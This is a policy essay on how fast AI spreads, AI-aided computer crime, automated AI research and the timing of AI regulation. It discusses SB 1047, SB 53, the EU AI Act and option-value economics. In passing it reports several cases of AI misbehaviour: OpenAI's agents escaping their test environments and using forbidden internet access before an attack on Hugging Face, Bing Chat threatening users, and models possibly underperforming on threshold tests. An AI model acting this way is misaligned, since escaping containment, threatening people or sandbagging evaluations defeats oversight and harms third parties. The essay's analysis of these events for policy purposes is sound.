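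Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals have. The share of US businesses telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in early 2031; if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach 50% in spring 2029. Either would be far quicker than electrification. But the survey counts a shop that drafts its adverts with a chatbot the same as a bank that has rebuilt its back office around AI, so these dates are for early adoption, not adaptation.

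AI use has grown among larger companies without a matching rise in reported benefits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. This roughly fits the diffusion argument but supports it only modestly, because the firms judged the effect themselves and a yes-or-no answer cannot show whether those that had already gained are now gaining more.

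Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured the effect of AI at several stages of software production. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that coding activity rose by up to 180% and releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If both percentages applied to the same developers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3). Some of the extra code may be experiments that nobody meant to publish, and some may be awaiting human review. Either way, anyone who judges AI's economic effect by how much code it writes will overestimate that effect.

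The national figures also look ordinary. Thompson (2026) notes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, although Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training them because AI would obviously outperform them within five years.

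However, national averages can hide losses in a small group. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If AI is the cause, the effect took years, not decades, possibly because a firm can stop hiring beginners long before it has reorganised its work. Slow diffusion would then protect people who already have jobs better than people looking for their first one.

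AI may not be the cause, though, because jobs exposed to AI differ from other jobs in several ways. People can do many of them from home, for example, and firms may have hired fewer beginners because they found it hard to train them remotely. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing equally exposed jobs that do and do not allow remote work.

People who think AI is spreading at record speed prefer to count users, and ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion a week. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that making a product available is not the same as diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. They also dismiss a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, since it apparently had only 200 million a year later. This second argument is much less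 convincing now, because even if the figures count users differently, growth clearly continued after the curious had tried ChatGPT.

The number of users is still a poor measure of productivity, because someone who asks for one recipe counts as much as a programmer who uses the chatbot all day. But it is a good guide to how many people are exposed to harms that can occur without any firm reorganising, because they require only a person and a chatbot. One example is the delusions that some users develop while talking to a flattering model.

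There are similar disagreements about surveys of professionals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. The gap is so wide that the surveys must have asked about different things or reached different people. Neither figure measures how often a patient's treatment changed as a result.

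The AI Futures Project makes a better point when it notes that many doctors started using chatbots on their own, without waiting for a hospital to approve and install them. The group argues that the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at the most cautious. Its example is Grok, the social network X's built-in chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. The company took it down briefly, and people then went back to asking it factual questions.

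Slow diffusion helps only if institutions use the extra time to adapt. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that at least 11 high-level panels have recommended ways to prepare for the next pandemic since the swine flu pandemic of 2009. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations, though a report published shortly before Covid had put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward spending on relief more than spending on preparation, and they think preparation is even worse in cybersecurity. Their own account makes it hard to be confident that institutions will adapt just because they have decades to do it.

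### Predicted harms and actual ones

Sceptics can point to the prominent warning that AI-generated fakes would distort the 2024 elections, which many people expected but which largely failed to come true. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, includes one from December 2024 on this subject. According to its title, they looked at 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". In September 2025 they named election manipulation as an example of a widely predicted risk that had not materialised.

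Seventy-eight is the number of fakes they examined, not an estimate of how many existed. A collection of known cases also leaves out fakes that nobody recognised, and it cannot show how many votes changed. But the warning was about a flood of fakes, which people would have noticed. The absence of a flood is weaker evidence about whether AI can persuade people in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI outperformed professional canvassers at this, at least for a short time.

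Some harms arrived that few people had predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the popularity of AI companions and the cases of "AI psychosis" surprised most observers. They also discuss Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and in 2021 published a forecast called *What 2026 looks like*. His technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but his predictions about society were mostly wrong, as he has acknowledged. This counts against inferring social harms directly from new capabilities. It also supports studying how people use AI, because nobody can prepare for a harm that nobody has thought of.

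AI-aided computer crime was predicted, and it has happened. According to Obsolete's *Will AI Break the Internet?*, apparent amateurs used AI in 2026 to break into more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and several South Korean banks, and paid as little as $50 per successful intrusion. The article calls for a freeze on frontier AI development, so its author has a motive to emphasise the harm. But the Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages*, which opposes heavy regulation, also says that AI-enabled attacks are rising. The NCSC found the same for Britain.

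The Cato Institute describes a week in November 2026 when services at Microsoft, several banks and the Federal Aviation Administration failed. Many people blamed AI or suspected an attack. Some of the failures came from routine faults and equipment updates. Others, including those at the banks, followed a rush to install security patches for weaknesses that AI had discovered. In October, AI tools had found a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, and it was so serious that many sites went offline until their owners fixed it. AI therefore contributed to some of the disruption without any attack, and it may have prevented something worse. A count of AI's harms based on that week's news reports would have been badly wrong.

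### Misuse

Computer crime is the main gap in the diffusion argument. A bank has to choose a product, train its staff, satisfy its regulator and redesign its work before it can profit from AI, but a criminal can use AI to rob the bank without doing any of this. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They said they had always argued separately that slow diffusion limits the effect on jobs and growth, and that the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Thompson accepts their argument about jobs but rejects their optimism about misuse, which is consistent because the two arguments are separate.

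Narayanan does not always separate the two arguments. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, published as *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he said that bottlenecks would delay AI's effects, "both good and bad", by decades, a claim that is too broad on his own account.

Slow diffusion may make misuse worse, because the defenders are often organisations that adopt technology slowly. Suppose criminals learn to use a new capability within a month, and a hospital needs two years to fund and install the matching defence. The hospital is then exposed for 23 months. The length of its exposure depends on the gap between the two adoption times, so the hospital can be at risk even if technology generally takes decades to spread.

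*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related argument about organisations with lagging security. Some could underinvest without much consequence because attackers had little economic reason to target them. AI changes the economics of each additional attack, so these organisations will face more attackers, more often. It should also let attackers exploit newly discovered weaknesses sooner, so even an organisation that caught up with today's best defenders would be too slow.

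The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, reached a similar view in June 2026. The Guardian's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) quotes their warning that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years". Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the agencies believe that AI's offensive abilities can no longer be limited to well-meaning users.

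Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably answer that defenders can use AI too. A company can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its software before an attacker finds them, and Google has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. Some defences also avoid the slow stages of diffusion. When the maker of an email service improves its filter against fraudulent messages, every customer benefits at once, including a hospital that has done nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor think such defences matter more than training models to refuse, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster.

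But this answer is about where the balance between attackers and defenders could end up. An expert consultation by the US National Academies, described in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, concludes that AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term, since it reduces the time, skill and effort they need. With enough investment, the advantage may later pass to defenders. One of the consultation's authors says the central task is to shorten the wait for that shift. Its length depends largely on how fast defenders adopt new tools, so the data on slow adoption are a reason to worry that it will be long.

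Computer crime is probably an extreme case. Somebody who wants to make a biological weapon also doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, but still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that mid-2025 models supplied that skill. For each kind of misuse, it is useful to ask which delays the attacker still faces.

### Automated AI research

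Another reply, from the AI Futures Project, would undermine even the economic half of the argument. The group accepts that factories and other industrial users face real barriers, but its forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated, skilled at using AI and quick to try their own newest models. If those models can do AI research, each generation can help build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. In 2025, the group expected this to begin within two to ten years. The resulting systems could then work to remove other barriers to adoption, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

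Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many bottlenecks lie outside the software, so an AI system cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, somebody has to try a drug or an economic policy on people to learn whether it works. The AI Futures Project answers that such delays are partly due to how much data current systems need. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive need not take the two decades that self-driving cars took. This is a good reply about driving, but it is weaker for medicine, where even a fast learner must wait five years to find out whether a patient survives that long after treatment.

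The two sides disagree less than it may seem about how abruptly AI will advance. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, without a single moment of take-off. The AI Futures Project's model also has no sudden jumps, though its growth becomes very steep. In a footnote to their September 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

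The July attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample to their claim that risks come more from deployment than from development, because no customer had adopted the main model behind the attack.

The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes mostly from AI companies. In 2025 the head of Microsoft said that AI wrote 30% of its code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise that work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the ratings are even roughly right, this growth is striking. But the software data from Demirer and colleagues suggest that the amount of code is a poor measure of what it achieves.

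Independent evidence is less favourable to the idea. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay arguing, from two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from unpublished work to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind that work rejected both results. Two cases are very few, the researchers already had their own answers in mind, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, but the results suggest that agents can become good at engineering well before they have good research judgement.

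How much this matters depends on the share of the work that still needs people. If AI takes over a share a of the researchers' work and does it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / (1 − a)

If AI did 26% of the work (a = 0.26), research would go at most about 1.35 times as fast. The limit is five times at 0.8 and twenty times at 0.95. Actual gains would be smaller, because AI does not work instantly and experiments also need computing power. Both sides can look at the same progress and stay confident, because the limit is fivefold while people still have to do a fifth of the work, but twentyfold if their share shrinks to a twentieth. Outsiders have little way of seeing that happen, because the companies do most of the measuring themselves.

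## The record of early and late regulation

Governments must decide when to regulate AI even if they cannot see how quickly it is advancing inside companies. Cochrane says they should wait until they have experience of the harm. His opponents reply that by then it will be too late to do much about it. Both sides appeal to history, often citing the same argument from a 1980 book.

### The Collingridge dilemma

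David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* that people seldom control a technology well. In its early stages, he wrote, they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, and by the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

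Croy (1996) describes Collingridge's example, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed the design of cars, but nobody could foresee what cars would do to the air or to the way people live. Later everybody could see the effects, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that change also faces a political obstacle, because by then a technology has supporters who gain from keeping it.

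Critics of AI regulation tend to rely on the first half of the argument. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that we do not yet know enough about AI's shape and economics to govern it. Governance researchers tend to rely on the second half. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, warns that the opportunity to set up effective rules may not last. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how well countries have prepared for the possibility of sentient AI, cites Collingridge to argue that they should build institutions now, without waiting for proof.

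Some writers don't fit this pattern. Adam Thierer, a long-standing opponent of precautionary rules, quotes both halves of the Collingridge dilemma in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem the Collingridge Dilemma Technological Determinism* (2018). He rejects the conclusion that governments should step in early, and complains that people who recommend this rarely say exactly what governments should do. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, calls for broader AI governance but warns that the EU's AI Act may be premature and could commit institutions to the wrong course.

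Ball also worries about getting stuck with a bad arrangement, and in effect he applies the second half of Collingridge's argument to the law. A regulation also acquires supporters, such as the agency that enforces it and the firms that have paid to comply, so a mistaken rule can be as hard to remove as a mistaken technology.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the problem was hopeless. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money. To know how much to spend on it, you have to predict how serious the mistakes will be, and Collingridge said that nobody can do that early on. Croy's own answer is that ignorance comes in degrees. People in 1990 could not foresee everything about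 electric cars, but they could foresee far more than people in 1908 could about cars.

AI in 2026 is closer to Croy's electric car. Nobody knows how it will change society, but researchers can already test what a model can do and investigate incidents. Collingridge's advice also applies to rules. A legislature can easily repeal a duty to report incidents, but a ban that drives an industry abroad may do damage that repeal cannot reverse.

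### Encryption, bomb-making and tobacco

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, take their examples of governments going too far from the early internet. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared criminals would use the software to hide from the police. It proposed that products include a back door for investigators, and in 1993 it opened a criminal investigation into Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who had released an encryption program. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996, and by 2000 court rulings and executive decisions had removed most of the restrictions. Encryption went on to protect online shopping and banking.

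The other case began with the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version Congress passed in 1999 applies only to people who knowingly help someone commit a crime.

Feinstein's bill and the restrictions on encryption were excessive, but they support writing narrower rules more than waiting to regulate. Both addressed real dangers, since Feinstein acted after a bomb had killed 168 people and criminals do use encryption. The government's mistake in both cases was to restrict many innocent people in order to reach a few guilty ones. More experience of bombings would not have improved the first draft of Feinstein's bill.

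Kapoor and Narayanan's own account of the internet also includes a case of government doing too little. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan credit better software and rewards for reporting flaws with most of the later improvement, but they grant that government action on security could plausibly have reduced the damage in the meantime.

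Tobacco is the standard case of acting too late. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A year later, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote him and two other sources without naming them, and ask readers to guess who said what. The other two quotations come from a 1990 paper by the physicist Fred Singer, who thought climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time", and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI bill.

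Similar wording does not show that two arguments are equally bad, because people also ask for more evidence when they honestly need it. Tobacco and oil companies behaved badly because they told the public that the science was unsettled when their own research had warned them of the harm. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

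Tobacco is an imperfect comparison for AI. Hiscott (2025) points out in *Smokescreen* that, unlike cigarette makers, some leaders of AI companies publicise the risks of their products, though she adds that they may hope to influence the rules that follow. There is also no body of research on AI catastrophe comparable to the medical evidence on smoking in 1964. But AI companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't, as OpenAI did in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The history of tobacco is therefore a better argument for making companies disclose what they know than for restricting their products.

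Delaying regulation also does not leave a technology without any law. *The California Report* discusses the prosecution of the student who released the Morris worm in 1988, and concludes that courts apply existing criminal, contract and tort law when specific rules are missing. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a recent example. However, courts usually act only after the damage has occurred.

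### How people choose their examples

Anyone can compile a convincing list of examples of either mistake. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* lists alarms about chemicals and other products, starting with the 1959 cranberry scare. Because it includes only scares that its compilers consider unfounded, it can't be used to estimate how often scares are unfounded.

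The European Environment Agency's two-volume *Late lessons from early warnings* has the opposite bias. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that most of its cases are ones where governments took no preventive action despite an early warning. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency also looked for precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but found no example strong enough to include in the first volume, in 2001. It suggested the millennium bug as a possible case for later. *Late lessons II chapter 1 introduction* admits that this left a gap, which Hansen and Tickner's chapter tries to fill.

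PreventionWeb reports that a review of 88 alleged false alarms found only four clear cases. This is a useful correction to lists like the American Council's, because it suggests that critics are far too quick to call a warning false. But PreventionWeb's further claim, that precaution is nearly always beneficial, does not follow. Somebody had already called all 88 warnings false alarms, so they are not a sample of all warnings. The review also counted a false alarm only if a government regulated because of it, which leaves out mistaken warnings that everybody ignored. And a true warning can lead to a bad rule, as with encryption.

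The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to a fair sample. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how he took 31 cases from Edward Lawless's earlier list of public controversies between 1948 and 1971, then judged each warning with about 30 years of hindsight. He could not choose his cases to suit a conclusion, since Lawless had chosen them before anyone knew how most would turn out. Warnings that reached the press from scientists at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates, which is a reason to take a published experiment on AI more seriously than a campaign.

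Mazur sampled controversies, so he could not count technologies that did harm before anybody objected, or harmless ones that never worried anyone. To find out whether governments usually act too early or too late, a researcher would have to choose technologies while they were new and follow all of them for decades.

A similar problem affects attempts to measure how much early digital rules held back innovation. For example, an economist can compare the number of new apps, or investment in young firms, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, using other countries as a control. A fall relative to those countries would be a real loss. But the same figures leave out the leaks and misuse of data that the law prevented, because nobody records a leak that did not happen. They also count every lost app equally, including one that could survive only by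 selling its users' data. The title of *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* raises the question of whether such an app should count as innovation. That question is a little too simple, since a law that reduces the number of new apps will probably stop some good products as well as bad ones, and a count of apps cannot separate the two.

### The quarrel over SB 1047

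In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. It aimed to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for yearly outside audits. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, notes that the state would not have dictated the plans' contents.

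Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". He also said that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, so he evidently took both halves of Collingridge's argument seriously.

Ball had already set out the case for waiting in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*. He said he would not necessarily be shocked if dangerous models arrived soon, but thought governments would still have time to act. In his view, waiting would be disastrous only if models went suddenly from harmless to catastrophic, if nobody controlled the dangerous ones, and if governments then did nothing for 6 to 18 months. He listed several ways control might fail. By late 2026, most of his assumptions can be checked.

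| What could make waiting fail | Ball's view in 2024 | The record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models suddenly become catastrophic | The most believable of his conditions | Hacking skills rose fast, but testers saw them rising |
| The most advanced models are open from the start | Highly unlikely | The leading models remain closed |
| Developers of closed models control them badly | Unlikely, because they monitor users | OpenAI's own agents escaped from its tests |
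| Developers of open models soon copy dangerous abilities | Only reckless companies would release them | Open models trail the leaders by months |
| Governments stay indifferent | He did not believe it | California legislated within a year of the veto |

Ball was right about several things. The July attack did far less than $500 million of damage, and politicians have not been indifferent. His mistake about control is understandable, because he was thinking of customers who might misuse a model, whereas OpenAI failed to control agents it was running itself. The gap between closed and open models is a bigger problem for his case. If it is only months, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, a government that sees a dangerous ability in a closed model has little time to act before anyone can download a similar one.

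Ball also asked his opponents to prove too much. Waiting can fail without any sudden jump if the danger grows faster than a legislature can work. In April 2026, a model took over one of AISI's simulated networks for the first time. Eight months later, AISI reported that two models had beaten its hardened network. *Transformer* warned that legislation might take 24 months once a model had crossed a danger line. California was faster, but its next law took effect 15 months after the veto. New York's law applies from about 18 months after the legislature's vote. At any of these speeds, a state that began work in April 2026 would not have had a rule in force by December.

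An executive can move more quickly, and the White House did when it began, in practice, to require tests before the release of leading models. But acting quickly can also cause problems, as when safety filters that the administration had reportedly demanded got in the way of Hugging Face's own security team in July. An opinion piece in China Daily (2026) had argued in April that it was premature to regulate against the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, and had preferred standards set by the industry. The trouble with the filters supports that warning, but the events of the months after the piece appeared do not support the view that governments could safely leave the matter to the industry.

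The laws that followed SB 1047 require less. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require yearly outside audits or a means of shutting models down. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar, and Illinois has also passed a narrower law.

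In the two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no AI system is known to have caused a disaster on the scale the bill describes, so on a strict reading he lost nothing by waiting. But California adopted the idea of safety plans within a year, which suggests that this part of the bill was not premature. The parts the state dropped, such as outside audits, look more useful after July 2026 than they did in 2024, though nobody can know whether an audit under SB 1047 would have covered OpenAI's test environments.

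The narrower law, SB 53, was also too narrow for the incident that followed. It makes loss of control over a model reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. This helps explain Toner's complaint that no frontier AI policy in force would have required OpenAI to tell anyone. Even lawmakers who wait for evidence have to guess what the next incident will look like.

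### Thresholds and deadlines

SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act both used computing power to decide which models needed extra attention. A developer can estimate the computing power that goes into training a language model from the approximation

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, called parameters, and D is the number of words or word fragments it reads in training. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just below the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model could pose a systemic risk, and less than a tenth of California's 10²⁶.

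Such a threshold is attractive because a company can calculate C before it builds anything, but C measures the effort put into a model rather than the danger it poses. In September 2024, six months after the European Parliament approved the AI Act, OpenAI released o1, a model that became more capable by reasoning for longer before it answered. Making a model reason ten times as long uses far more computing power but doesn't change C.

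Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, sees this as part of a pattern. The EU first aimed its law at particular uses of AI. When general-purpose models appeared, it added a last-minute section on them, with a threshold for training. Then the technology changed again, and officials had to adjust further through a code of practice. Leicht thinks SB 1047 would have had the same trouble. He wrote in July 2025, just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and he welcomed the vote. But he did not think anyone knew enough to write comprehensive rules, and he admitted he could not say what the ideal law would contain.

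*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers what regulators could do if larger training runs stopped being the main source of progress. They could demand more openness from developers, look for another bottleneck to control, or build up their own expertise. Creating an artificial bottleneck would be the riskiest option, because it could keep benefits from the public and protect established companies from competition.

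Casper and colleagues defend computing thresholds for a more modest purpose. If a developer that crosses the threshold only has to register its model, an error leads to a little unnecessary paperwork. An error is much more serious if the developer may not release the model, so the government then needs a better measure of danger. This argument seems right. Computing thresholds were out of date within months as a way to identify dangerous models, but they still work tolerably well for deciding whom to question, since a company that trains very large models is likely to have something worth asking about. They also meet Collingridge's test if officials can change the number without a new law.

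The EU also struggled to keep to its own timetable. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed the first set to December 2027 and the second to August 2028. Companies were still waiting for many of the technical standards that would tell them how to comply.

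Here the word "premature" fits the deadline rather well, because lawmakers had set a date for obeying standards that did not yet exist. The concern behind the duties was not premature, because software that screens job applicants or borrowers is already in use, and the evidence that such systems can treat people unfairly is much stronger than the evidence for catastrophe. People who want governments to deal with present harms first should therefore regret the delay. Sceptics can fairly say that the EU was too ambitious, but we cannot judge from the postponement whether the duties would have done more harm than good, since no company has yet had to obey them.

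### How much evidence a rule needs

Opponents of SB 1047 often asked for "evidence-based" policy. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 colleagues, including Narayanan, made a careful version of this demand. They argued that a "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks behind it. They also asked for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with older tools, and for a plan that would match possible discoveries with responses.

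*Transformer* noted that this plan closely resembles if-then commitments, in which a company or government promises to take a specified precaution once a specified capability appears. It argued that the law should require companies to make and keep such promises, but that it was too soon to write the triggers into law. Leicht is more doubtful, because a vague trigger leaves companies uncertain, while a precise one tempts them to make a model underperform on the test. He also points out that politicians get little credit for a law that may have no effect for years.

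Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that governments that demand too much of it will systematically neglect some risks. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Another reason is that some harms are hard to measure. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a group, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits, which is much harder to detect. Researchers may also overlook problems outside their own societies, such as caste discrimination in India.

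A short run of successes is weak evidence that an unprecedented disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. Yet even if each flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the shuttle would have survived nine flights about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) argues that people can sometimes predict a disaster that has never happened before. That takes a good theory, which nobody has for loss of control over AI, so the argument shows that we cannot dismiss the risk but not how large it is.

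Casper and colleagues would avoid the impasse by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they do it, mainly by requiring them to keep records and share them with others. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a rule that packets must list nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, though not always a decisive one. But they think ignorance is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

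Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for AI regulation. Governments would set up institutes to test models. Developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks and let outsiders do the same, report incidents, and document how they would shut a system down. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine goals in full and five in part, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute. Some newer American laws have since filled a few of the gaps.

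An obvious worry is that the paperwork will grow. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. They also argue that if process rules lead to stricter ones, it will be because lawmakers found the resulting information persuasive, as should happen in evidence-based policy. The second point is good, but they assume, without measuring it, that a mistaken registration requirement has practically negligible costs. Process rules are also harder to separate from substantive ones than they suggest. If a company may not release a model until an outsider has assessed it, and few outsiders are qualified, the requirement will work like a temporary ban.

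Record-keeping can also backfire. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because a plaintiff may later use the document in court. Casper and colleagues see this as a reason to make records compulsory, and would let courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. That would discourage companies from leaving dangers out of their records, but it would probably also encourage them to have lawyers write the risk assessments.

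Casper and colleagues are harder on Bommasani's group than the disagreement warrants. They complain that five of the 17 authors had business interests that the article did not disclose. The group should have disclosed them, but the omission does not make its argument wrong. By July 2025, Bommasani and most of the same colleagues were recommending that governments encourage tests before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. These recommendations are close to Casper and colleagues' own programme, and Narayanan, one of the best-known sceptics about catastrophic risk, supports them.

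People still disagree about when a government may restrict a model before it has done harm. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) suggests accepting weaker evidence where AI systems are closely connected to one another and to essential services, because a failure in one could spread before anyone had time to study it. This would cover AI that helps run a power grid, for example, but not an app that writes speeches. The approach is more helpful than a single standard for all AI, although someone would still have to judge how closely connected systems must be before weaker evidence is enough. Economists have formally studied how much a government gains by waiting for better information.

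Some preparation is useful whether regulation should come early or late. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity to regulate advanced AI now, because hiring and training people takes so long that governments may not be ready if they wait until the uncertainty clears. A country that never needed strict rules would have wasted some money on experts. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, cites early rules on cyber activities as examples of over-extension. Better-informed officials might have avoided some of those mistakes too.

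The July attack illustrates how evidence-seeking rules might have worked. Casper and colleagues propose that developers register advanced systems whether or not they plan to release them, which would have put OpenAI's research model on a government list. They also propose requiring timely reports of substantial incidents. Under a definition like California's, OpenAI would not have had to report the forbidden internet access that its staff saw in late May. If the definition had included containment failures that had not yet hurt anyone, a regulator could have received a report roughly six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

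## Economic models of acting now or waiting to learn

In the 1970s, economists studying land use worked out what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. A government that leaves a wild valley alone can still approve building there next year, but if it lets developers build and people later come to value the valley more, nobody can restore it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) developed this idea, which economists now usually call option value.

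### Two kinds of irreversibility

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives a formula for option value from a choice between preserving land (0) and developing it (1):

option value = E[max{B(0,θ), B(1,θ)}] − max{E[B(0,θ)], E[B(1,θ)]}

B is the future benefit, θ is what people do not yet know, and E means the average over the possibilities. The term before the minus sign is the benefit a government can expect if it learns θ before choosing, and the term after it is the benefit it can expect if it has to choose on today's information. The difference is never negative, because a government that learns nothing useful can still make the choice it would have made anyway. The difference doesn't depend on the government disliking risk.

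Even when waiting has a positive option value, an irreversible action can be the best choice if its benefits are large enough, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value*. Waiting also gains nothing if people cannot resolve their ignorance, as an OECD chapter on the subject points out.

Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument. Sceptics say that a rule is hard to undo because firms can't recover the money they spend to comply, while supporters of early rules say that the harm is hard to undo. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows that the first consideration favours waiting and the second favours acting early, and that small changes in the numbers can determine which is stronger.

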